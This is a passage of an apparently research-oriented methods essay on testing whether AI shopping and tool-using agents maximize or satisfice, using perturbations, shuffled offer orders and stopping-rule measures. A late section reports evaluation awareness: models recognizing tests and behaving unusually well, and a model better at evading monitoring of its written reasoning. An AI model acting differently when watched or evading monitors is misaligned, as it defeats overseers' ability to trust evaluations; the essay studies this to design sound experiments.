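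*Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) sets out two more predictions, which a log of the pages opened makes testable. A satisficer that stops before it has seen everything buys the last offer it opened. It is also more likely to stop when the best offer so far is a good one. Neither prediction holds for an agent that uses what economists call fixed-sample search, where it decides in advance to open, say, three pages and then buys the cheapest offer.

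People who shop online seem to behave more like fixed-sample searchers. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) rejected a model in which people check one store at a time and know the distribution of prices, partly because shoppers went back to stores they had already visited. The prices shoppers had seen also did not affect whether they kept looking. A working-paper version, *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing Behavior*, found that fixed-sample search still fitted better than a model in which shoppers learn the distribution as they search.

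Dean describes results on book purchases from the browsing records of 152,000 web users. Buyers used the cheapest store 63% of the time and overpaid by $2.60 on average. Most of that loss came from passing over cheaper stores they had already visited, since they overpaid by $1.99 compared with the cheapest of those. Dean warns that the data have little power to separate the models, and that users may visit a page without understanding it. The second warning also applies to an agent's tool log.

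### Recording provisional choices

A log shows which options someone opened but not what they thought of them. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found a way to record a person's favorite option at every moment of the search. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven operations. The researchers knew which amount was largest, but the students had to do arithmetic to find it. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students missed the best amount in almost 38% of 657 choices. The failure rate ranged from 7% with ten simple sums to 65% with forty complicated ones.

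In the main experiment, 76 other students could select any sum at any time and change their selection as often as they liked. The computer picked a random moment within a two-minute limit and counted whatever the student had selected then. Students learned which moment it was only after the round, so they had an incentive to select each better sum as soon as they found it. Economists call the resulting sequence of provisional selections choice-process data.

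Satisficing implies two conditions on such data:

1. Every switch must be to an option of higher value.
2. There must be a threshold such that the person stops searching if, and only if, the selected option is above it.

A student who selects sums worth $3, $1 and $4 in turn breaks the first condition. A student breaks the second by settling for $6 in one round, although $10 is available, and continuing to search after selecting $8 in another.

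Most students came close to meeting the first condition. For almost 70% of them, more than nine in ten switches were consistent with it, and 68 of the 76 did better than at least 95% of simulated students who clicked at random. For the second condition, Caplin and colleagues pooled these 68 students and estimated one threshold for each version of the task.

| Number of sums | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
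| Threshold, simple sums | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
| Threshold, complicated sums | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The fit varied a lot between students, and for a few it was worse than guessing.

The study also tested two other explanations. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large sum immediately would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If they had read every sum and made arithmetic errors, the errors needed to explain their final choices would have produced many more switches to worse sums than the researchers saw. That model also predicted too few mistakes. With forty simple sums, it predicted students would miss the best one 25% of the time, but they missed it 38% of the time.

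### Eye-tracking evidence for a gradual rule

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, reached a different conclusion by tracking people's eyes. They recruited 41 hungry Caltech students, who first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then had three seconds to choose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, knowing they might get to eat one of their choices.

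The researchers compared three stopping rules. Under the first, a student looks at as many snacks as time allows and takes the best. Under the second, satisficing, the student stops at the first snack above a threshold. Under the third, a hybrid, the chance of stopping rises with both the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far.

The hybrid rule fitted the students' choices best. The chance that they stopped at a snack rose gradually with its rating and never exceeded 50%, even in the first two seconds, when they still had time to look further. If they had been satisficing, it would have jumped from near zero to 100% once the rating passed their threshold. The chance of stopping also rose steadily with the number of snacks seen, whereas students who used all their time would have stopped abruptly at the end.

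A gradual curve alone is not strong evidence against satisficing, because pooling people with different thresholds can produce one. So can a threshold that varies randomly from one decision to the next, which Caplin and colleagues allowed for. The 50% ceiling is harder to reconcile with satisficing, because a snack with the top rating of 5 passes any threshold on the scale. Perhaps a glance of a third of a second gives only a rough idea of a snack's value, and another glance takes almost no effort. Working out a seven-step sum takes much more effort, which gives people a reason to stop when they find a good option.

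Experimenters should therefore measure how often an agent stops at each price and check whether the curve is a step or a slope, rather than assume a sharp cut-off. A slope in one agent's rollouts would be more informative than a slope in pooled human data, which mix different people.

### What agents' logs show so far

An agent's harness already logs every tool call. The shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* generally inspected both products before choosing, though some models committed early. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, found that most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and contacted all of them.

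*CAVEAT* includes a much larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When the site steered shoppers towards certain products, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the request but wasn't the best. Without the steering, it bought the best product in 90% of runs.

A follow-up test suggests that when the agent stopped on page 1, it was picking the best of a small sample rather than satisficing. The researchers asked for a product that was best on two attributes, such as weight and battery life, and varied which one they mentioned first. In 86 of 100 runs, the agent bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned attribute among those it had inspected. An agent that took the first acceptable product would have no reason to do this so consistently.

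Logs can also be ambiguous. In the moisturizer example from *MemoryArena*, the models that found the better deal looked at the first product, went back, looked at three more, and bought the fifth. A maximizer would behave this way, but so might a satisficer with a price threshold below the first product's $19.99, since the models bought the last product they opened. Experimenters can resolve this by changing the order of the products and observing how the models respond.

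### Imposing the order

We can't rely on an agent to vary its search order enough on its own. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, which produced 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical lists score 1, and the average was 0.87. The arguments the models passed to the tools overlapped less, with an average score of 0.69.

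If each supplier has its own tool, the agent will probably call the tools in much the same order each time. An agent that starts with a's tool in 95% of runs will buy a in at least 95% of them, whether it is maximizing or satisficing. The order may vary more if a single tool opens any supplier's page and takes the supplier's name as an argument. The models in the study are also fairly old; the newest are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent may still not try every order often enough, and an order it chooses itself may reflect what it expects to find.

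The better solution is a tool that returns one offer per call, in an order that the harness shuffles before the run. To keep the agent from seeing several new offers at once, the harness should return only one per turn, even if the model makes several calls in that turn. It should also tell the agent whether any offers remain, and keep earlier offers available to buy. A page that fails to load should count as a technical fault, because the point at which an agent abandons a failing tool is a separate question.

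The experiment should hide supplier names and anything else that hints at the price until the agent opens the offer, because a maximizer that expects one supplier to be cheaper has good reason to start there. If all the offers look equally promising beforehand, any order is as good as any other, as *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) notes, so imposing one does not disadvantage the agent. Using the same shuffle for every menu and skipping whatever is out of stock also guarantees the single search distribution that the stricter version of the satisficing hypothesis assumes.

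Choice-process data are easier to collect from agents than from students. After each offer, the experimenter can copy the rollout, tell the copy that the catalog has closed, and have it place an order at once. The original continues with no mention of the copy in its context. If the copies made after one, two and three offers buy c, then b, then a, the agent's preferred offer is improving as it searches. If a copy buys c after seeing both c and b, the agent isn't ranking offers by price, or has misread one.

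### Showing the best offer last

The clearest test offers a, b and c at $100, $110 and $125, and lists a last. Searching is free, and the agent knows that three offers are in stock. A maximizer opens all three and buys a. A satisficer that accepts any price up to $130 buys the first offer it sees, which is always b or c. If the order is shuffled instead, the satisficer buys a in a third of all runs, but in none of the runs where a comes last.

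This test also detects an indifferent maximizer, which reads all three offers and then picks one at random. Such an agent buys offer a in a third of the runs where a comes last, and the log shows three calls instead of one.

But an agent with a habit of taking the first item would also never buy a when a comes last. Such habits are common. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, describes the bias in *Magentic Marketplace* towards the first proposal received as giving fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. According to PriceBench, a model must overcome this bias before we can identify its preferences. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found a milder bias in AI shoppers, which chose the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. They also warn that balancing positions can disguise the problem, because a model that always takes the first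 of two products will then choose each half the time and appear indifferent.

The control shows offer e first. Its $200 price is above the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer skips it, but an agent that always takes the first offer buys it. Adding d detects an agent that always opens two offers and buys the cheaper one.

| Order shown | Maximizer | Satisficer | Takes the first item | Best of the first two |
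|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | a after 3 calls | c after 1 | c after 1 | b after 2 |
| e, c, b, a | a after 4 | c after 2 | e after 1 | c after 2 |
| e, d, c, b, a | a after 5 | c after 3 | e after 1 | d after 2 |
| a, b, c | a after 3 | a after 1 | a after 1 | a after 2 |

The third row alone separates all four agents. If d is not on the menu, separating them takes both of the first two rows. The fourth row distinguishes a maximizer from a satisficer with a very strict threshold, say $105. Both buy a in every row, but when a comes first, the satisficer stops after one call, while the maximizer also checks b and c. The maximizer must not know that $100 is the lowest possible price, or it could also stop after one call.

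An agent that habitually takes the last item would look like a maximizer in the first three rows, where a comes last. Showing the items in the order b, c, a, e distinguishes the two, because a maximizer goes back to buy a, whereas an agent with the habit buys e. Memory can also affect the choice. In the snack experiment, students chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 37.6% of the time if they had looked at four others since. An agent should do better because it keeps its whole transcript, but the experimenter can check by varying the position of a and seeing whether the agent chooses it less often when it comes early.

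### A maximizer that pays for each search

When each call costs money, a maximizer also stops early. Suppose each call costs k dollars, each new price is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $200, and the agent wants to minimize the price plus the fees. This test needs fresh random prices because, with the five fixed offers, the agent learns something about the remaining offers each time it opens one.

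If the best price so far is r, the next price beats it with probability (r − 100)/100. When it does, the average saving is (r − 100)/2. The expected saving from one more call is therefore

(r − 100)/100 × (r − 100)/2 = (r − 100)²/200.

The agent should stop once this is no more than the cost of a call. Setting it equal to k gives a stopping price of

r = 100 + √(200k).

At $2 per call, √400 is 20, so the agent stops at $120 or less. At $8, √1,600 is 40, so it stops at $140 or less.

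| Best price so far | Expected saving from one more call | At $2 per call | At $8 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $0.50 | Stop | Stop |
| $120 | $2.00 | Either | Stop |
| $130 | $4.50 | Continue | Stop |
| $140 | $8.00 | Continue | Either |
| $160 | $18.00 | Continue | Continue |

Dean shows by working backwards that the agent doesn't need to plan more than one call ahead. With one offer left, the rule above is clearly right. With two left, if the best price is above r, one more call is already worth its cost, so the agent should continue. If the best price is at or below r, the agent would stop after the next call whatever it found, and that one call isn't worth its cost, so the agent should stop now. The same argument works for any number of remaining offers.

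A maximizer therefore does best by using a fixed threshold, just as a satisficer does. At $2 per call, the cost-conscious maximizer and a satisficer with a $120 threshold make the same decision at every step, whatever the menu or its order. If the range of prices stays the same, the experimenter can tell them apart only by varying the cost per call. At $8 per call, the maximizer buys at $130 and the satisficer keeps looking. To collect enough cases in which they differ, the experimenter can select random sequences whose first price falls between $120 and $140.

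Changing the range of prices would also move the maximizer's threshold. If every price rises by $50, so does the optimal stopping price. But a satisficer might also raise the price it accepts when everything becomes more expensive, so changing the search cost gives a cleaner test.

The instructions need to state the range of prices, because the same threshold can be optimal under many different beliefs. *Feasible Search Behavior* proves a general result of this kind. For instance, an agent that stops at $130 when calls cost $2 seems to stop too early, but this is optimal if it thinks prices can reach $325.

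An agent's threshold might also stay fixed when the cost changes because the agent can't work out the right one. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested models on a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize and every check reduces its value. Even a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the optimal policy when told how likely each box was to hold the prize. But agents often explore by a fixed routine that ignores costs, and *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even leading models don't reliably follow the cheapest plan when tool costs change. A version that gives the agent the formula can test for this. If its threshold then moves from $120 to $140, the agent was willing to take costs into account but hadn't done the calculation.

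Stopping earlier at $8 also doesn't by itself show that an agent maximizes. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found that stating a price per call changed when agents stopped but not what they stopped on. A maximizer should become more willing to buy at $130 but still refuse $180. If the agent accepts both more often, it is just stopping sooner regardless of the offer.

The students in Caplin and colleagues' experiment adjusted their thresholds only partly as the theory predicts. They set lower thresholds for complicated sums, which take more effort to check, as predicted. But they also set higher thresholds when there were more sums to choose from, though the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. The researchers suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in everyday life.

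### Thresholds that move during the search

A satisficer may lower its standards after seeing several bad offers. To test for this, the experimenter can show the same $125 offer first in some runs and after offers at $200 and $180 in others. An agent with a fixed threshold would buy it equally often in both. If the agent buys in 40% of runs when the offer comes first and in 90% when it comes third, its threshold has probably loosened.

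A maximizer that doesn't know the range of prices would do the same, since two expensive offers suggest that cheap ones are rare. If the agent knows the range and each price is drawn independently, it can't predict later prices from earlier ones, so a maximizer should ignore them. The fee must also stay constant. In *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), a searcher decides in advance how far to look, and its optimal threshold then depends on how much of the search it has already paid for. An agent that has bought ten quotes in advance can look at the next one for free, so it should be pickier until they run out.

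Going back to an earlier offer is another sign of a moving threshold. Suppose the agent passes over a $125 part, sees offers of $200 and $180, and then buys the $125 part although more offers remain. A satisficer with a fixed threshold would never do this, and neither would a maximizer that knows the range and pays a constant fee, because nothing has happened to make $125 good enough to stop at if it wasn't before. A fixed-sample searcher might also go back, so the experimenter should check whether the agent always stops after the same number of calls.

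A threshold that can move in any direction for any reason would fit every possible log, so the hypothesis has to limit how the threshold can move. If it can only loosen during a run, an agent that sometimes buys at $125 on the first call shouldn't pass up $115 on the third. Caplin and colleagues ran a similar test on their students, who had reason to become less demanding because later selections were less likely to count. Of the choices that could test a loosening threshold, 32% contradicted it, compared with 24% for a fixed threshold, so the simpler hypothesis did better.

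## Changing the environment while keeping the outcome classes

A threshold can also move because the search environment changes, such as when a price changes, calls are limited or a tool stops working. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the environment that leaves the definitions of the outcome classes unchanged, and an experimenter can predict how each kind of agent should respond to it. If supplier a raises its price from $100 to $115, an order from supplier a still belongs to class a, because the sorting function depends on which offer the agent ordered, not on its price. The menu also stays the same, unlike in tests that add or remove offers.

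### Predicted responses

The table compares a maximizer that picks the lowest price, a satisficer with a $130 threshold, and a cue-driven agent that takes the first offer on the page unless another has a badge. The harness shuffles the offers before every run. Without perturbation, the maximizer always buys offer a, the satisficer buys offers a, b and c a third of the time each, and the cue-driven agent buys each of the five offers 20% of the time.

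| What changes | Example | Maximizer | Satisficer | Cue-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | a rises from $100 to $115 | Moves from a to b | No change | No change |
| Quality above the threshold | c falls from $125 to $105 | No change | No change | No change |
| An offer crosses the threshold | c rises from $125 to $135 | No change | Drops c; a and b rise to 50% each | No change |
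| Budget | The agent may open three offers instead of five | a falls from 100% to 60% | No change | No change |
| Reliability of a tool | The one-click button for a breaks, but the order form still sells a | Uses the form and buys a | Uses the form or takes the next acceptable offer | May keep pressing the button |
| Surface feature | d gets a "best seller" badge | No change | No change | d rises from 20% to 100% |

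In the budget example, the agent can order only what it has opened. If it can open only three of the five offers, chosen at random, a maximizer sees and buys a in 60% of runs. Otherwise it buys b if it has seen b (30% of all runs), and c if it hasn't (10%). The limit doesn't affect a satisficer, which never needs a fourth offer because only d and e cost too much.

The rows where neither a maximizer nor a satisficer should react are also useful, because they can reveal an agent that weighs prices gradually, with no cut-off. Such an agent would buy c more often at $105 than at $125, although at both prices c is acceptable but not the cheapest.

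Price changes can also narrow down a threshold that, based on the original five prices, could be anywhere between $125 and $180. The experimenter can raise c's price in steps of $5 and record how often the agent buys it. If the agent buys c in a third of runs at $130 and in none at $135, the threshold lies between those prices. A gradual decline would suggest that the threshold varies from run to run, or that the agent has none.

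### Agents that keep searching a useless source

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026) changed the reliability of a search tool and the number of actions an agent could take. Each question depended on two facts and came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. An agent could search, look up a keyword or submit an answer, with eight actions in total.

The environment made the source fail by returning a paragraph that belonged to a different question. In some runs the source worked throughout, and in others it failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked at first and failed from the third result on. No fixed habit suits all of these patterns. An agent that gives up at the first bad result loses the questions where the source recovers, and one that never gives up wastes its whole budget when the source doesn't recover.

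To learn how the agent judged each result without influencing what it did next, the researchers copied the conversation at every step and asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. Agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models also recognized a paragraph with a needed fact as useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. For Qwen2.5-7B, that figure was only 57%.

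Most agents kept searching even after five useless judgments in a row. At that point, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, although Haiku got 114 of the 284 right when the harness made it answer. The agents' own estimates don't explain this well either. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own reported estimates favored answering immediately.

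### Why the comparison has to hold time constant

The researchers had registered a measure called the integration index before the main runs. It is

I = h(4–5) − h(1–2),

where h is the probability that the agent answers right after that many failed results in a row. An agent that stops because bad results pile up should have a positive index.

An agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has read, also produces the same pattern. When a source fails from the start, the fifth useless result is also the fifth result of the run, so this agent never answers after one or two useless results and often answers after five. In simulations it scored +0.50, higher than an agent that actually counted five useless results.

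The solution is to compare runs at the same step. Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In the first, the agent judged all five useless. In the second, it judged the third useful and the last two useless. An agent that counts consecutive useless results should be more likely to stop in the first run, while an agent that considers only the step number should be equally likely to stop in both. The contrast, Δ, is the probability of answering when every result so far looked useless, minus the probability when the latest looked useless but an earlier one looked useful. The researchers calculated Δ separately after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average. They left out the final action, when even an agent that ignores the evidence has a reason to answer.

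| Simulated agent | Index I | Contrast Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at action 6 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Answers at the deadline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Answers after seven useless results in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last agent does count evidence, but eight actions are too few for this to show in its behavior. To detect a threshold, an experimenter has to give the agent enough actions to reach it.

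For the four open-weight models without help, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02, so a longer run of useless results didn't make them more likely to stop. A negative value can arise when an agent stops because it found something useful earlier. The index was also misleading for a real model, Qwen3-32B. When the prompt told the model its budget, its index rose to +0.32, which suggested that it was responding to the evidence. But its Δ was 0.00, and it was stopping earlier, mostly based on time.

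The researchers adopted Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, so they registered it as the main measure for 300 new questions. All 19 predictions held. Without help, the four models' Δ ranged from −0.09 to −0.03, and after five useless judgments the three smaller models answered at most 3% of questions.

### Equal success with different stopping rules

The researchers also built a version in which, after five useless judgments in a row, the harness removed every action except submitting an answer. They compared this enforced stopping rule with a prompt that stated the budget, counted down the remaining actions and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Then they doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16.

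| Agent | Success with 8 actions | Typical answering action, limit 8 → 16 | Searches and lookups, limit 8 → 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told its budget | 46.4% | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 47.4% | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told its budget | 31.2% | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 32.8% | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |

The success column averages over all six patterns of failure, while the other columns cover sources that failed throughout. With eight actions, the two versions of each model succeeded about equally often. Doubling the budget revealed the difference between them, because the agents that knew their budget kept searching until the new deadline, with almost no gain from the extra searches.

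An agent that waits until the deadline to answer may still be maximizing. When searches carry no penalty, an agent whose only goal is a right answer loses nothing by using them all, provided it answers in time. Waiting is harder to justify when each call deducts 0.05 points and a right answer earns one point, yet the smaller models still answered at the deadline under that scoring. Similarly, in a purchasing test with a long catalog, an agent that browses until its limit and one that stops at a good price may buy equally cheap parts. Only changing the limit would distinguish the two.

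The agents may have stayed with the failing source because leaving it meant giving up on finding evidence. To test this, the researchers added a backup search tool that always worked. The prompt described it as slower and more expensive, and recommended it when the ordinary search wasn't helping. When the ordinary search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 5% of these questions, compared with 50% when the ordinary search worked.

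A real alternative helped some models a lot, but no unaided agent became noticeably more likely to leave as useless results accumulated. The two Qwen3 models typically left after the first bad result, which is sensible when a good substitute is available. Δ can't detect a threshold that low, because such an agent rarely stays long enough to get several bad results in a row.

Most of these models are small. Claude Sonnet 5, the study's most successful agent, was the only one whose stopping decisions partly followed the evidence when unaided. It still ran out of budget on 45% of the failing-source questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

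### When a working tool silently breaks

An agent may have formed a habit of using a tool before that tool fails. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* tests agents in this situation with office tasks such as finding a meeting time and drafting an invitation. The agent has 15 tools for looking up free times, in three groups of five. All take the same inputs and have neutral names, but only one group works at any moment. Tools in the other two groups return a failure with no explanation.

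Each run lasts 90 turns. Group A works at first, and group B takes over after turn 15. After turn 40, the researchers save the session and continue it in three ways: A starts working again, group C works for the first time, or nothing changes and B keeps working. They branch each of the two changed sessions again after turn 65. Continuations of a saved session share the same history up to the save, so a difference between them can't come from how the run began.

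The table gives the share of turns in which each model completed the task after turn 40, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | B keeps working | Return to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The no-change control helps separate the effect of a change from the baseline failure rate. Gemini completed only 74% of turns after the return to A, but it completed only 80% when nothing changed, so the return itself did little harm, far less than the change to C.

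GPT-5.5 completed most tasks after the change to C, although it sent only a quarter of its lookup calls to C. It kept trying the other groups in the same turn. If extra calls carry no penalty, an agent that cares only about finishing the task has no reason to avoid this. DeepSeek tended to stick to one group. In one run, it relied on A from the start. When two A tools failed, it noted that everything had failed, took a time from a time-zone tool and drafted the invitation without trying another group.

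An agent can only persist in a habit it has already formed, so the researchers checked whether B had received at least 80% of the lookup calls just before the change. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the agents in these runs later omitted C, the working group, they almost always went back to B. MiMo met the standard in only two runs, so its problem was mainly a failure to settle on a working group rather than an unwillingness to leave one.

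### Prices, ratings and badges

ABxLab, the system behind *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, changes a shopping site without rebuilding it by intercepting each page and rewriting it before the agent sees it. In the main experiment, 17 models chose between two products from the same category. The experiment used 50 product pairs and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" Eight messages promoted a product and two presented it unfavorably. Each model saw every pair with each message on one product, on the other, and on neither, which makes 1,500 trials per model.

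The researchers repeated this with pairs of products that had equal ratings, and then changed the prices so that they matched within each pair too. They ran more than 80,000 trials in all. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. For the two negative messages, a positive number means the chance moved in the expected direction.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Message | Message, equal ratings and prices |
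|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +20 | +37 | +56 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +76 | +13 | +53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5 | +65 | +30 | +93 | +1 | +10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | – | +10 | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano is close to the cue-driven agent in the table of predictions, since it took the first product it saw almost regardless of anything else. Llama 4 Maverick looks more like a maximizer with an unusual ranking. It favored the better-rated product and used price when the ratings were equal. A strict ranking that puts ratings first would also produce such strong responses, which the study calls biases.

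The messages shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points in the original pairs and by 53 when ratings and prices were equal. Much of their effect may therefore come from breaking near-ties. A maximizer that is indifferent between two products can use a message to pick one without contradicting its ranking. A message can also be informative. The most effective one claimed that the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The 30 people who chose from the same pairs were much less responsive, and only the messages had a statistically significant effect on them.

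Testing a message at equal prices shows whether it has an effect but not how strong the effect is, because a choice rate can't rise above 100%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the message until their agent chose it only half the time. With six of the messages, the agent chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium needed to bring that rate down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If these figures carried over to the purchasing agent, a badge that offset a 1.6% premium wouldn't make the agent prefer b at $110 to a at $100. A badge that offset a 21.4% premium would, but it wouldn't make the agent prefer c at $125 to a.

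The same method can tell a satisficer from a maximizer that values badges. Suppose both prefer a badged b to a plain a when each is priced at $100, and the experimenter then raises b's price. The satisficer uses the badge only to choose among acceptable offers, so it keeps buying b until the price passes its limit of $130. The maximizer treats the badge as worth a fixed sum, say $30, so it also stops buying b at $130. If a's price then falls to $80, the maximizer stops buying b at $110, while the satisficer's limit stays at $130.

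### Did the agent notice, and could it have acted?

If the price of item a rises to $115 and the agent keeps buying it, the agent may have read the new price and ignored it, or may not have read it at all. To check, the experimenter can copy the rollout after the agent opens the page and ask the copy for the price, as in the failing-source study.

Experimenters can also make a failure signal clearer to test whether the agent missed it. In the set-shifting study, the researchers replaced an unexplained failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro adapted no better, so missing the failure probably wasn't their main problem. The evidence is thin, though, because only five runs of GPT-5.5 and four of DeepSeek used the new message.

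Discarding every run in which the agent missed the change would remove satisficing runs and keep those that looked like maximizing. A satisficer that stops at b never opens a's page, so it can't know that a now costs $115. To test whether the change is legible, experimenters can run separate rollouts in which they tell the agent to read every offer and report the prices.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) avoid the problem by showing the agent everything in advance. Their agents could visit four rooms with different kinds of messages, such as coding problems or criticism. Each session began with a tour in which the agent previewed every room and wrote a short description that it could consult while choosing. The researchers then added costs and rewards to see whether the choices changed. This kind of tour works well for testing how an agent ranks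 options, but it would spoil a test of satisficing because the agent would no longer have to search.

An agent may also notice a change and be unable to respond. A script should confirm that every class on the menu is still reachable after the change, and a version with explicit instructions can show whether the agent can respond. In the set-shifting study, the researchers told agents to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch groups after a failure. They scored each run by multiplying together the shares of lookup calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, so both could adapt but didn't do so by default. MiMo and Gemini barely improved, so we can't rule out that they lacked the ability.

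The same check works for surface features. When ABxLab's instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared, so the agents could disregard them when they had a reason to.

### Did anything else change?

Experimenters can easily catch accidental differences by comparing snapshots of the starting states. If they raised a's price, only that field should differ. But a single change in the database can alter several of the agent's beliefs. Buecheler and colleagues cite evidence that varying one price in a prompt may also change language models' assumptions about competitors' prices and other details the prompt leaves out. To reduce this risk, they show both products in full and keep the competitor's price fixed. A model may still read a high price as a sign of quality, so the purchasing agent's listings should state that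 every part meets the same specification and has the same warranty.

ABxLab provides another check by matching prices. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick favored the cheaper product by 93 points. When the program also matched the prices, the product that had been cheaper lost its advantage, so the model had been responding to price and not to some other feature of cheap products.

A badge also adds words to a listing, and these might attract attention regardless of their meaning. Buecheler and colleagues control for this by giving the competing product a neutral sentence of the same length. They also test two neutral sentences against each other, which should produce no premium for either product.

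Changing the budget can run into limits elsewhere in the harness. When the failing-source study doubled the number of actions, some of Qwen2.5-7B's runs exceeded the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers reran the affected condition with a larger window. Without the rerun, an experimenter might have attributed the cut-off to the agent's stopping rule.

### Did the change reveal the test?

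Some models can tell that they are in an experiment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, as the news site Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model revealed this awareness in about 13% of cases. When the researchers suppressed internal representations linked to fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less and sometimes misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good behavior.

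GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also reports that the new model is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Two months earlier, OpenAI had updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

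A purchasing agent that suspects a test may check every supplier because it expects someone to grade its thoroughness. It would then look like a maximizer in the sandbox, though it might satisfice in ordinary use. If its suspicion is equally strong in every condition, the experimenter can still compare conditions but can't safely extend the results to ordinary use. If the perturbation itself causes the suspicion, the comparison is confounded too. For example, if option a's price jumps to $9,999 and the agent starts reading every page, it may be responding to the price or to a suspicion that someone planted it.

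Realistic changes, such as a supplier raising prices by 15% or an ordering tool going down, reduce this risk. The experimenter can also search the agents' reasoning for mentions of tests. The set-shifting researchers found explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 pieces of reasoning and in 37 of MiMo's 44,240. That is reassuring about those two models, but a word search can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra was already often aware without saying so.

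It therefore makes sense to ask a copy of each finished rollout how likely it thinks it is that the rollout was a test. The question itself will raise some suspicion, so the absolute answers mean little, but a perturbed condition is suspect if its answers are much higher than the control's. Experimenters can also tell the agent in half the rollouts that it is in a test. If this changes how many offers the agent opens or how often it buys a, its choices depend on whether it thinks someone is evaluating it. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that they don't, because the agent may have assumed it was in a test in the other half too.

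## How many rollouts to run and which statistical test to use

An agent that orders the same part in 20 rollouts may order a different one in the 21st. The hypotheses predict probabilities, such as a satisficer having zero probability of ordering d while a is in stock, but rollouts only provide frequencies. The experimenter therefore has to decide how many rollouts to run and how large a discrepancy to attribute to chance.

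### When zero orders count as never

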